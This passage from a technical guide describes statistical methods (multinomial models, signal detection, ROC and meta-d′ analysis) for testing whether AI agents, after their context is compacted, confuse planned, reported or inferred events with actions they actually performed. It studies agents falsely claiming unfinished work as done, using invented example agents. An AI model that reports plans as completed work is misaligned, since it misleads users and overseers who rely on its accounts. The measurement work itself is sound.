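D × (1 − d) × a(performed) + (1 − D) × b × g(performed)

where D and d are the values for planned events. The correct answer, "planned", has the corresponding two terms plus D × d.

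The raw scores can differ widely even when source memory is equal for all four sources. Suppose the agent has the same D, d and b as before and guesses "performed" 55 percent of the time, "reported" 25 percent, "planned" 15 percent and "inferred" 5 percent. It will get 64 percent of performed events right, 51 percent of reported ones, 47 percent of planned ones and 42 percent of inferred ones.

| Number of sources | Parameters | Free proportions |
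|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |

Having more proportions than parameters doesn't guarantee a unique solution. If the agent's guesses about recognised and unrecognised events produce the same mix of answers, the tester can't tell from the table how many came from each. The tester should therefore keep one assumption from the three-source model by setting D for lures equal to D for one of the sources. The other parameters can then vary, though some estimates will be very imprecise in a small sample.

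An agent may not detect lures as well as it recognises real events, so this assumption should be checked. One way is to refit the model assuming that the agent never detects lures and only guesses that they are new. For the second agent, this changes D only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.83, and d from 0.50 to 0.48, because the agent called few lures old. The choice of assumption will matter more if an agent often calls lures old, and the tester should then report both results.

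The model can also accommodate more detailed source labels. An agent may remember that a backup was reported but not whether the user or a tool reported it. *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory* (Symeonidou, Lee and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured the same distinction in people. Its 67 participants saw words on nine background images: three of lakes, three of car races and three of garbage. In the test, they chose one of the nine images or answered "new". If a word had appeared on a lake, choosing a different lake counted as the correct category but the wrong image. The model has one parameter for remembering the exact image and another for remembering only the category. In an agent test, "reported" would be the category, and the user, the tools and the other agents would correspond to the individual images.

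A different extension covers memories with two independent features. In *The importance of truth*, Ford and Nieznański (2025) gave 82 students statements marked as true or false and as important or unimportant. The model estimated how often the students remembered both marks together and how often they remembered each one separately. For statements they clearly recollected, the estimate for joint memory was 0.42 when the marks were "true" and "important" but no more than 0.06 for any other combination. A tester could use this model to test whether an agent that remembers a report also remembers that nobody has checked it.

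### Checking the fit

Software finds the parameter values that make the observed answers most likely, then compares the observed counts with those the model predicts. The usual measure of misfit is

G² = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / predicted)

where the sum runs over all cells of the confusion table. G² is zero when the predictions are perfect and grows as they get worse. The four-source model with one assumption has 15 parameters and 20 free proportions, which leaves five degrees of freedom. At the usual 5 percent level, the tester rejects the model if G² exceeds 11.07.

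G² can also test whether source memory differs between the four sources. The tester fits the model once with a separate value of d for each source and once with a single value for all four. If G² rises by more than 7.81, the limit for the three parameters saved, a single value is not enough. Berres and colleagues simplify the model in a fixed order, first testing whether item memory is equal across sources, then source memory, then guessing. Deciding on the order in advance prevents a tester from trying different combinations until one gives the desired result.

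Answers from the same trace are usually correlated, which can raise G² enough to reject a correct model. One remedy is to refit the model to each sample from the bootstrap over scenarios described earlier. Another is a hierarchical model, which gives each participant their own parameters but assumes these come from a common distribution. *TreeBUGS* is a free software package for fitting hierarchical models of this kind, with the two-source model as its main example.

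For agents, each scenario would take the place of a participant. A scenario with five versions and five events per version yields only 25 answers, too few to estimate 15 parameters from that scenario alone, so the hierarchical model also has to use information from the other scenarios. Berres and colleagues ran both a pooled and a hierarchical analysis to check whether their results depended on the method, and agent testers could do the same.

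**A model can fit the data perfectly even when its parameters don't measure what their names suggest.** Suppose an agent recognises every event but remembers no sources, and guesses from plausibility, answering "performed" for 90 percent of test runs and 20 percent of deployments. If all the performed events in the test are test runs and all the planned ones are deployments, the two-source model fits perfectly and gives d = 0.7, although the agent has no source memory. Rotating the sources across event types makes test runs and deployments equally common among performed and planned events, so the estimate of d falls to zero.

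Plausibility can affect memory and guessing in opposite directions. *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* (Schaper, Bayen and Hey, 2022) describes a common finding that people remember the source better when it is unexpected, such as shampoo in a kitchen, than when it is expected, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. But people tend to guess the expected source, so the two effects can cancel out in a raw score. Whether agents show the same pattern is unknown, but a compressor might well give more space to a surprising source than to a routine one.

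### A dispute over the order of the branches

In the standard model, d applies only to events the agent has already recognised. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, compared this "Item-Source" model with a "Source-Item" model that reverses the order. In the reversed model, people may remember an event together with its source, and if they don't, they may still recognise the event alone. "Item memory" therefore covers recognition with or without the source in the Item-Source model, but only recognition without the source in the Source-Item model.

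Cooper and colleagues applied both models and a standard accuracy score to the same data. In one task, 18 younger and 18 older adults judged whether an object had changed sides in a picture. The older group was worse at both item and source memory on the standard score, but only the difference in source memory was significant under both models. In a second task, 12 younger and 12 older adults recalled whether objects had appeared at the top or bottom of a screen and rated their confidence. The standard score showed no significant difference between the groups. The older group had worse item memory under the Item-Source model, but not under the Source-Item model.

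The groups were small, and the estimates may differ only slightly even though one method gave a significant result and another did not. But Cooper and colleagues also reported that the Source-Item model fitted the second task much better, with a G² of 42.5 against 126.9, and took this as a reason to consider that model more seriously.

Kellen and Singmann (2017) objected that the order of the branches doesn't imply a theory of memory if each parameter has the same meaning throughout the tree. In the models for the second task, some parameters changed meaning between branches, which explained the difference in fit.

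Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017) accepted this criticism in their reply, *Assumptions behind scoring source and item memory impact on conclusions about memory*, and withdrew the argument from fit. They maintained that the choice of model affects the conclusions even when both models fit equally well. In their example, patients with brain damage remember an event with its source 40 percent of the time and healthy people 60 percent. When this fails, both groups recognise the event alone 80 percent of the time. The Source-Item model therefore gives both groups the same item memory, 80 percent. In the Item-Source model, item memory also includes the events remembered with their source, so it is 92 percent for healthy people and 88 percent for patients.

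Both sides have a point, and the practical lesson is to define the parameters before comparing them. Suppose repeated compaction removes half of the remaining source information but no events, so that the second agent's d falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while D stays at 0.8. In the Source-Item model, item memory would rise from 0.67 to 0.75, although the agent recognises as many events as before, because more of the events it recognises now lack a source.

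For agents, the Item-Source order is easier to interpret because a summary can include an event without its source, as in "backup taken", but can hardly include the source of an event it omits. The tester can also report D × d, the share of all events that the agent remembers together with their source, which is the same in both models.

### Guessing when the memory is a text

A person who has forgotten a source may pick an answer almost at random, but an agent whose software always selects the most probable answer will answer the same question about the same summary the same way every time. So saying that this agent guesses "performed" with probability 0.8 may seem odd.

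The guessing probability makes sense when it describes a set of events rather than a single answer. A probability of 80 percent means that the agent answers "performed" for 80 percent of the recognised events whose source it can't determine. A guess is an answer that depends on something other than evidence about the source, such as the order of the options or how plausible the event is, so it can be completely predictable.

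*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) makes a similar distinction for factual knowledge in language models. It separates answers based on exact recall from those based on guesswork or on heuristics, such as inferring something from a person's name. Models, too, can therefore reach a correct answer in several ways, but the paper studies facts learned in training, so it doesn't establish how a model treats a summary.

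The multinomial model doesn't fit answers based on weak evidence well, such as the hint in "backup taken" that the agent made the backup itself. The model allows only for remembering the source or guessing it, so it counts an answer based on such a hint as one or the other. Signal detection models, which treat evidence as a matter of degree, may describe such answers better. Bröder and Meiser consider them the more adequate theory of source monitoring but recommend multinomial models as practical measuring tools. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* (Schütz and Bröder, 2011) found multinomial models at least as valid as signal detection models for measurement.

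The second is an answer based on false evidence. For example, the agent answers "performed" for the planned test run because the summary records it as "tests pass". The agent isn't guessing in any ordinary sense, but the basic model has no branch for such errors, so they will usually appear as a guessing bias towards "performed". Cooper and colleagues included a parameter for false recollection in their second task, but they needed confidence ratings to estimate it. With agents, the tester can read the summary, unless it is encrypted, and analyse these events separately.

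A low d can also have more than one cause. Kuhlmann and Symeonidou, in *A Storage-Retrieval Extension of the Two-High-Threshold Multinomial Model of Source Monitoring*, point out that in people it can mean either that the source was never stored or that the person failed to retrieve it. Similarly, for an agent, it can mean either that the compressor left the source out or that the agent overlooked it.

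Recognition also means something different for agents. If a summary doesn't mention a service restart, the agent can't tell whether the restart never happened or the compressor dropped it. An agent that answers "never occurred" for everything the summary omits will reject every lure and every dropped event. Its D for real events then only measures how many it can still find in the summary.

Testers can check whether the parameters work as intended by changing something that should affect only some of them. For example, they could tell one copy of the agent that most of the probed events were only planned and another that most were performed. Both copies have the same summary, so a and g should differ between them, but d should not. If d also differs, the model isn't separating memory from guessing for that agent. Bell and colleagues couldn't make as clean a comparison because their two groups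 had studied different proportions of advertising and may have paid different amounts of attention to the labels.

A second check would add "the user reports" to half of the reported entries in the summaries. This should raise d for reported events and leave the guessing parameters roughly unchanged. Psychologists have run comparable validation experiments on people, but their results can't establish that the parameters separate the same processes in a language model.

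## Discrimination, response bias and confidence

The multinomial models count every answer as either a memory or a guess, but a summary often gives an agent something in between. "Deployed, status 0" is strong evidence that the agent carried out a deployment. "Deployment done" is weaker, and the single word "deployment" in a list of progress is weaker still. Signal detection theory describes decisions based on such graded evidence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory*, accuracy in these decisions depends both on how well the evidence distinguishes two states of the world and on how cautious the decision maker is. The theory measures each separately.

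### Two agents that discriminate equally well

Suppose an agent has to say whether each event was performed or only planned. The theory assumes that every event gives the agent some amount of evidence for "performed". This amount follows a bell-shaped distribution for each kind of event. Performed events give more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. The agent answers "performed" when the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion, and "planned" otherwise.

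The tester needs two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of performed events that the agent calls performed. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of planned events that it also calls performed. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for this and other common tasks.

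d′ is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, and an agent that can't tell actions from plans has a d′ of 0. The criterion is 0 when it lies halfway between the averages. A negative c means that the agent says "performed" too readily, and a positive c means that it is reluctant to.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Performed events called performed, H | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Planned events called performed, F | 0.42 | 0.23 |
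| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| z(F) | −0.20 | −0.74 |
| d′ | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| c | −0.54 | 0 |

These two invented agents discriminate equally well, but Agent A reports 42 of every 100 plans as done and Agent B only 23. In a trace where the agent performed 80 percent of the events and only planned the rest, Agent A would still be more accurate, at 83.6 percent compared with 77 percent for Agent B. A tester who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose Agent A, even though it makes nearly twice as many false claims of finished work.

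The remedy also depends on which of the two measures needs to change. Instructing Agent A to say "performed" only when the summary records a result could shift its criterion. Raising d′ requires better evidence, usually a better summary, or an agent that makes better use of the summary it has.

### Where the criterion should be

A criterion of 0 is best only if both errors are equally costly and both kinds of event are equally common. If correct answers cost nothing, the criterion that minimises the average cost is

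c = ln(β) / d′

where β is the number of planned events per performed event, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss.

Which error costs more depends on the action. Falsely remembering a backup is worse than forgetting one, whereas forgetting a payment is worse than falsely remembering it, because the agent pays twice. Suppose the worse error costs 4 units in each case and the other costs 1, and that the agent judges 100 performed and 100 planned events:

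| Criterion | H | F | Cost for backups | Cost for payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, −0.54 | 90% | 42% | 178 | 82 |
| Agent B, 0 | 77% | 23% | 115 | 115 |
| Best for backups, 0.94 | 42% | 5% | 77 | 236 |
| Best for payments, −0.94 | 95% | 58% | 236 | 77 |

Agent A's bias is close to ideal for payments but far from ideal for backups. No single criterion suits both, so a tester should calculate c separately for actions with different stakes and compare each result with the best value for those stakes.

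The best criterion depends on how often the agent performs the actions it plans, as well as on how serious each kind of error is. If the agent performed 80 percent of its backups and only planned the rest, β would be ¼ × 4, or 1, and the best criterion would be 0 again. An agent used to such traces may therefore look biased in a test with equal numbers of actions and plans, even if its criterion suits its normal work.

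### Curves from ratings and probabilities

One hit rate and one false-alarm rate describe the agent at a single criterion. To see how it would do at others, the tester can ask how sure it is of each answer. Suppose Agent B rates its confidence in 100 performed and 100 planned events:

| Answer | Performed events | Planned events | Running total, performed | Running total, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
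| "Performed", certain | 22 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| "Performed", fairly sure | 28 | 6 | 50 | 7 |
| "Performed", unsure | 27 | 16 | 77 | 23 |
| "Planned", unsure | 16 | 27 | 93 | 50 |
| "Planned", fairly sure | 6 | 28 | 99 | 78 |
| "Planned", certain | 1 | 22 | 100 | 100 |

Each row of running totals gives the hit rate and false-alarm rate at a different criterion. If the agent answered "performed" only when certain, it would say it had performed 22 percent of its actions and 1 percent of its plans. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Agent A's hit rate and false-alarm rate give a point on the same curve, further towards the lenient end.

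The area under the curve (AUC) is about 0.84 here. It is the probability that a randomly chosen action gets a higher "performed" rating than a randomly chosen plan, with ties counting as half. An agent with no source memory would score 0.5.

Estimating an ROC curve takes more data than estimating a single d′. *Multisensory processing impacts memory for objects and their sources* dropped a planned ROC analysis because curves from fewer than about 50 responses per condition can be noisy and irregular. With one planned event per trace, a tester would need at least 50 traces for even a rough curve.

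If the software reports the probability of each possible answer, the tester can use that instead of a rating. An answer of "performed" with a probability of 0.95 reflects stronger evidence than one with 0.55, and every cut-off between 0 and 1 gives another point on the curve. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used answer probabilities in a related way, to test whether three small models assigned higher probabilities to their correct answers than to their wrong ones in 168,000 trials of factual questions.

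Cacioli also tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, acts as a criterion. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the criterion, but it also raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, and one model's accuracy fell from 59.2 to 33.6 percent. Temperature changes which answer the model gives as well as its readiness to give it. To move an agent's criterion, a tester should therefore vary the stated costs or proportions and keep the temperature fixed.

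**The evidence may vary more for one source than for the other.** The formula for d′ assumes that it varies equally. If the tester plots z(H) against z(F), equal variation gives a straight line with a slope of 1. If the evidence for performed events varies more, the slope is lower, and d′ then depends on the criterion. With a slope of 0.8, for example, an agent could have a d′ of 1.37 when 42 percent of its plans pass as actions and 1.66 when it is cautious enough to let through only 5 percent. Its memory would seem to improve although only its caution had changed. A corrected measure avoids this:

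d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

where s is the slope. In the example, d_a is 1.47 at both criteria.

Language models have no standard slope, so a tester should estimate it for each agent. Cacioli's first paper reported slopes from 0.52 to 0.84. A second paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), corrected the scoring of the answers, grouped the probabilities differently and added a fourth model, and it reported slopes from 0.78 to 1.18.

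**Rates of 0 and 1 need a correction.** If an agent identifies every action correctly, z(H) is infinite. One remedy replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of events. Another, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to the number of "performed" answers and 1 to the number of events, whatever the rate. The log-linear rule is usually better because its estimates of d′ are less biased, and the bias is always downward.

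The log-linear rule also sets a maximum d′. A perfect score gives a d′ of 2.77 with five events per source, 3.38 with ten and 4.67 with fifty. Comparing the d′ of an agent tested on five events per source with that of one tested on fifty would therefore be misleading.

### Where threshold and continuous models disagree

The multinomial model predicts a straight ROC line for source judgements. Suppose an agent recognises every event, remembers the source of half and guesses the rest. If it guesses "performed" more often, its hits and false alarms rise by the same amount, so H is always F + 0.5. Signal detection theory predicts a curve:

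| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if sources are remembered or guessed | Hit rate if evidence is graded, d′ = 1.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 92% | 90% |
| 23% | 73% | 77% |
| 5% | 55% | 43% |
| 1% | 51% | 20% |

The predictions are almost the same at the criteria of Agents A and B, so a tester would need a lot of data to tell them apart. They differ most for very cautious agents. A developer may want an agent to mistake no more than 1 percent of its plans for actions. If the agent either knows the source or doesn't, it can meet this requirement and still claim half of its real actions. If its evidence is graded, it can claim only a fifth of them and would have to repeat or check the rest.

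Experiments on people have mostly produced curved ROCs for source memory. In *An Analysis of Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* (Slotnick, Klein and colleagues, 2000), students listened to words in a male or a female voice and later rated how sure they were of the voice. The source ROC was curved in the first two experiments. The continuous model fitted well for words the students were most confident they had heard, and the threshold model didn't. Neither model fitted the pooled results for all words.

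Pooling also lowered sensitivity, from 0.71 to 0.57 in the first experiment and from 1.86 to 1.41 in the second. The students had little information about which voice had spoken the words they barely recognised, so including those words moved the curve towards chance. A tester should likewise draw separate curves for events an agent clearly recognises.

A further check gave less consistent results. In z units, a continuous model predicts a straight line and a threshold model predicts a U-shaped curve. In the first experiment, the lines for source curved slightly upwards at the ends, as a threshold model predicts.

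*Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* raises a more basic objection, that ROC curves built from ratings can't refute threshold models. These models predict a straight ROC, but it can curve simply because someone who definitely remembers a source may choose "fairly sure" instead of "certain". The paper reports five experiments that changed people's response bias in different ways. A tester can do the same by telling each copy of an agent something different about how serious errors are. Each copy then gives one point on the curve without ratings. This works only if the instruction changes how cautious the agent is and not how carefully it reads the summary.

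### More than two sources

With four sources, the evidence no longer fits on a single scale. In *Recognition and Source Memory as Multivariate Decision Processes*, Banks (2000) proposed placing memories in a space with several dimensions, where each question about them corresponds to a line. The line for recognition runs from new events to old ones, and the line for source judgement runs from one source to the other. Banks tested the model in an experiment that used the same set of memories for recognition, source judgements and a third task. Another multivariate model, published by DeCarlo in 2003, is one of the two compared in the five experiments above.

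For agents, the dimensions could be the strength of the evidence for "performed", "reported", "inferred" and "planned". The agent would choose the source with the strongest evidence, adjusted for any bias toward particular answers. Four sources form six pairs, each with its own d′. An agent might easily distinguish its actions from the user's reports but not from its plans. If only one pair matters, a test with just those two answers is much simpler than fitting the whole model.

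Multidimensional models also allow for people knowing the source of an event they don't recognise, which the standard multinomial model rules out. In *Source memory for unrecognized items* (2008), people who had called a word "new" could still identify its source with some accuracy when told that 25 percent of the test words were old, but not when told that 75 percent were. People who expected few old words were apparently rejecting ones they partly remembered.

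An agent could do the same if it answers "never occurred" whenever a summary doesn't name an event explicitly. For example, it might reject "a restart of the web service" even though the summary says the user brought the site back up. Asking the agent for the most likely source even after it answers "never occurred" would reveal such cases.

### Whether confidence tracks correctness

Checking the events an agent is unsure about helps only if the agent tends to be less sure when it is wrong. Psychologists call this tendency metacognitive sensitivity. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) distinguishes it from calibration, which is whether stated confidence matches accuracy. An agent that is 80 percent confident in every answer and right 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to check.

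Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to apply ROC curves to confidence ratings. A type 2 hit is a confident answer that is correct, and a type 2 false alarm is a confident answer that is wrong. Varying the threshold for counting an answer as confident gives a type 2 ROC curve. The area under this curve, the type 2 AUC, is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness.

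In the table of ratings, Agent B was certain about 44 of its 154 correct answers and two of its 46 wrong ones. Its type 2 AUC is about 0.70, the highest possible with that d′ and those three levels of confidence, because it bases its ratings on all the evidence behind its answers. Fleming and Lau warn that the type 2 AUC depends on d′ and the criterion. An agent whose source memory gets worse after ten compactions will usually have a lower type 2 AUC too, even if it judges its own answers as well as the evidence allows.

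Their preferred measure, meta-d′, takes this into account. It is the d′ at which an ideal observer would produce the confidence ratings that the tester observed. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the agent's metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30 percent of the evidence behind the answers is missing from the confidence ratings. The method requires a task with two possible answers, such as "performed" and "planned". *HMeta-d* describes a hierarchical version that estimates meta-d′ for a whole group.

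Meta-d′ doesn't apply to open questions, so for these Cacioli's second paper calculates how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. The reduction ranged from 15 to 30 percent for the four models on one set of questions. Models with larger reductions gained more accuracy from skipping their least confident answers.

That paper also shows how unreliable scoring can distort such results. Its automatic scorer missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's, because it often failed when the answer was part of a longer sentence. With those scores, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence appeared was −1. After the correction, it was −0.8 on one set of questions and 0 on the other. A wrong label in the trace would distort a source test in a similar way, because a confident correct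 answer would be scored as a confident error.

The confidence scale also needs to be chosen carefully. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78 percent of models' confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers, so such a scale yields only a few useful points on a curve. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses meta-d′ to examine how scale design affects the ratings.

### Supplied and self-generated words in six models

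*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Saurabh Ranjan, Konstantina Sokratous and Brian Odegaard, July 2026) applies many of these measures to source judgements. Models saw pairs of words and had to copy the second word if it was present or make one up if it was blank. Later, they had to say whether the second word was external (supplied) or internal (their own), and rate their confidence from 1 to 6.

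The experiments involved no compaction and no tool actions, so they can't show what a summary does to source memory or whether models confuse plans with actions. The two sources are closest to "reported" and "inferred". All the test words came from earlier pairs, and without lures the researchers couldn't separate forgetting a pair from forgetting its source. The six models were four versions of Gemma 3 (with 12 or 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4, all open-weight and far weaker than today's frontier models.

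In the first experiment, the question about the source came right after each pair, either in the same reply or a few turns later. Every model identified all of its own words, since they were still in the text it had just written. Results for supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 got 94.4 percent right when it did everything in one reply and 100 percent when the task was spread over four turns.

In the four-turn version, Gemma 3 12B got only 47.9 percent of the supplied words right but all of its own. The paper describes the 47.9 percent as chance, but a model that was guessing would also have missed about half of its own words. Gemma could tell the sources apart to some extent and had a strong bias towards "internal". Most of the models were biased in the same direction in this experiment.

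Some of the errors began before the source question, when the model failed to copy the supplied word. This failure was the strongest predictor of a wrong source answer. These cases are hard to score because the model itself chose the word it wrote instead.

However, copying failures don't explain all the errors. When the task was spread over four turns, Gemma 3 12B's copying failure rate fell from 63.2 to 10.4 percent, but its accuracy on the supplied words it had copied correctly also fell, from 100 to 53.5 percent.

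**Delayed test.** In the second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before any source questions. They then saw only the first word of each pair. In half of the conversations, they also received feedback after every response, which named the correct source during the test. The averages for all six models were:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied words correct | 76.3% | 56.5% |
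| Self-generated words correct | 38.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of both | 57.4% | 56.6% |

Most of the models could barely tell supplied words from their own, with d′ close to 0. Without feedback, the models were far more accurate on supplied words. The researchers see this as support for the source-monitoring framework, in which supplied items have richer perceptual and contextual detail, but a model with no source memory and a preference for "external" would show the same advantage. Treating the averages as if they came from a single model gives a criterion of about 0.5 in favour of "external". Feedback removed most of this bias but didn't improve average accuracy.

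The pairs stayed in the same conversation during the test, so the models were failing to use a record they should still have had. But the researchers left the context length at the software's default, and if a conversation grew longer than that, the earliest pairs would have been missing. Feedback made the conversations longer, so missing pairs could account for part of its effect.

Llama 3.3 was the exception. Without feedback, its d′ was 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. With feedback and 10 pairs, it rose to 2.28, close to the limit of 2.77 for five words per source. The 2.01 is an average over 200 conversations, and its standard error implies a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the model must have been nearly perfect in some conversations and close to chance in others.

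Feedback had the opposite effect on Gemma 3 12B, whose d′ fell to −0.95 after 10 pairs. The model still distinguished the sources but tended to give the wrong label, whereas a model that had lost all source information would score about 0. Swapping all its answers would have produced a d′ of 0.95. The study doesn't establish why this happened. A tester who finds a clearly negative d′ should first check whether the agent has misunderstood the answer options.

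Feedback also multiplied the odds of a copying failure by 3.7. Unlike in the immediate test, these failures explained little about the source errors. Without feedback, the models correctly attributed 79.1 percent of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 67.9 percent of those they had not. With feedback, they did slightly better on the words they had copied wrongly than on those they had copied correctly.

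**Confidence.** In the delayed test, the models rated their confidence on average only 0.001 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Their ratings depended mainly on the model. One version of Gemma 3 27B chose the lowest rating three times in 12,000 answers, and Llama 4 never chose the highest. A fixed rule such as "check anything rated below 4" would therefore affect models very differently.

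The most surprising figure is Llama 3.3's type 2 AUC of 0.34, from the same condition in which its d′ reached 2.28. A value below 0.5 means wrong answers tended to get higher confidence ratings than right ones. But pooling the two sources can produce such a result alone. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 supplied words right, always rating its confidence 4, and 80 of 100 self-generated words right, always rating its confidence 5. Within each source, confidence is unrelated to correctness, so the type 2 AUC is 0.5. When the sources are pooled, most of the wrong answers have a rating of 5, and the type 2 AUC is 0.33.

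The paper attributes Llama 3.3's low figure to a difference of this kind. For supplied words alone, the model's confidence tracked correctness better with feedback than without it. The same problem could arise in a test with four sources if an agent is more confident about its plans than about the user's reports, so the tester should calculate a separate type 2 AUC for each source.

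## Errors in the summary and errors in reading it

Suppose an agent claims after compaction that it made a database backup, when the user had only mentioned one. The compressor may have dropped the words "the user reports", or the agent may have overlooked them in the summary. The wrong answer looks the same either way, but rewriting the compaction prompt helps only if the compressor dropped the words. If the agent overlooked them, it needs clearer instructions or a better model.

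Some wrong answers are unavoidable for any agent that has only the summary. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, in which case the agent can't tell from it which one happened. The rotated scenarios include such pairs by design, because the agent makes the backup in one version and the user reports it in another. If the compressor writes "backup taken" for both, even an agent that reads the summary perfectly has to guess which version it came from.

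### One set of probes under four conditions

To separate the compressor's errors from the agent's, a tester can ask the same questions under four conditions:

- **Full trace:** the agent answers before compaction, with the whole session in its context.
- **Summary:** a copy of the agent answers after compaction.
- **Independent reader:** a different model, which took no part in the session, answers from nothing but the text that compaction left.
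- **Labelled summary:** another copy of the agent answers from the same summary, to which the tester has added the correct source of each entry.

The tester assigns labels from the saved trace, using the rules given earlier, and adds no entries and changes no existing words. In the worked example, the labelled summary would be "Backup taken [reported by the user], time-zone bug [inferred] fixed [edit performed, result unchecked], tests pass [no source in the trace], ready to deploy [planned]."

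Suppose the agent gets 92 percent of the probes right with the full trace, 58 percent with the summary and 86 percent with the labelled summary, and the independent reader gets 64 percent. These numbers, and the differences between them, are invented:

| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace minus summary | 34 points | The total loss from compaction | The agent's answers from the full trace are stable |
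| Independent reader minus summary | 6 points | Sources that the summary kept and the agent missed | The reader finds all the evidence in the summary |
| Labelled summary minus summary | 28 points | Errors that explicit labels would prevent | The labels have no other effect |
| Full trace minus labelled summary | 6 points | Losses that labels can't repair, mainly omitted events | The agent reads labels as well as it reads the trace |

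The agent also gets 8 percent of the probes wrong with the full trace, and compaction can't be the cause of those errors.

Models can change their answers when they reread the same text. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), models made bullish or bearish decisions from companies' financial disclosures. Rereading the original changed 7.0 percent of decisions based on management reports and 5.7 percent of those based on earnings calls. All four compressors changed more than twice as many decisions, so compression had a real effect, but some of those changes were noise. A tester should therefore run the full-trace condition twice and report how much the answers differ.

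The full trace also has to fit in the context window. It fits easily at the first compaction, but by the tenth it may be several times too long. Setting a much lower compaction threshold solves this, but the summaries then cover shorter stretches of work than usual.

The agent reads its summary among tool descriptions and instructions to continue a task, whereas the independent reader only has to answer the question. If the reader does better, the summary contained evidence that the agent didn't use. The 6 points are a minimum because the reader can miss evidence too. For example, it might take "backup taken" as the agent's own work for the same reason the agent does. Using two or more models as readers and having people read a sample makes shared errors easier to detect.

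The difference in average accuracy can understate how often the agent misreads the summary. If only the reader is right on nine of 100 probes and only the agent is right on three, the difference is 6 points, although the agent may have misread nine entries. If both wrongly answer "performed" for the second test run, the summary probably contains a false statement. If their wrong answers differ, they are more likely to be guessing.

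**Labelled summary.** A compressor that always recorded the source could gain these 28 points. They overlap with the reader's 6 points, because a label also helps an agent notice evidence it would otherwise overlook. If the labels fix all of those misreadings, the remaining 22 points are due to sources missing from the summary.

Labels also make the summary longer and may repeat the words of the answer options. A tester can check whether length matters by giving another copy of the agent equally long notes with no information about sources. The labels should use different words from the answers, such as "the user told the agent" when the answer option is "reported".

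### Where earlier studies located the loss

No published experiment has all four conditions, but several make part of the comparison. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested memory systems over 50 sessions and compared an agent's answers from its own memory with its answers from the relevant parts of the original history. When the whole memory was in the prompt, as a summary is, they searched its text for the correct answer. They counted a writing error if the answer was missing, and a reading error if it was there but the agent got the question wrong. They treat the result as evidence of which stage likely failed, not as an exact causal breakdown.

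A text search can check whether a summary kept a fact such as a budget of $400. It works less well for sources, because a summary can mark an action as planned without using the word "planned", as in "still to do: restart". The independent reader therefore replaces the search.

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) counts an error as a failure to use memory if the agent had at least one relevant entry. When a question asks about a source, this rule could count the compressor's omission as the agent's error. For example, the entry "Backup taken" is relevant to a question about where the claim about the backup came from, but it doesn't name the source.

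The clearest evidence that the writer matters more than the reader comes from Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, write notes on 48 invented histories. Each model then answered 160 factual questions per history from its own notes and from the other model's:

| | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
|---|---|---|
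| From Llama's notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| From Qwen's notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Changing the model that wrote the notes changed accuracy by 10 to 13 points, while changing the model that read them changed it by less than 4. With the complete history, Qwen got 91 percent right and Llama 71 percent, but Qwen's advantage disappeared when both models had only notes.

Goyal and Ray attribute 80 percent of the lost accuracy to writing the notes and 6 percent to searching them, which leaves about 14 percent for reading. Rewriting the notes without the original history did not restore accuracy to 90 percent of the target level at any budget they tried. A tester likewise needs the saved trace to add correct labels, because a model that only rereads the summary would have to guess them.

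The share of errors that researchers attribute to writing also depends on how they define a writing error. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a system that answered LoCoMo questions from summaries alone and got 378 of 1,540 wrong. The paper classifies 41.3 percent of these errors as missing information. It counts overgeneralisation, such as replacing "Sweden" with "her home country", separately, though a reader can't recover the country from that phrase either. A summary can obscure the source of a claim in the same way by replacing "the user confirmed" with "confirmed".

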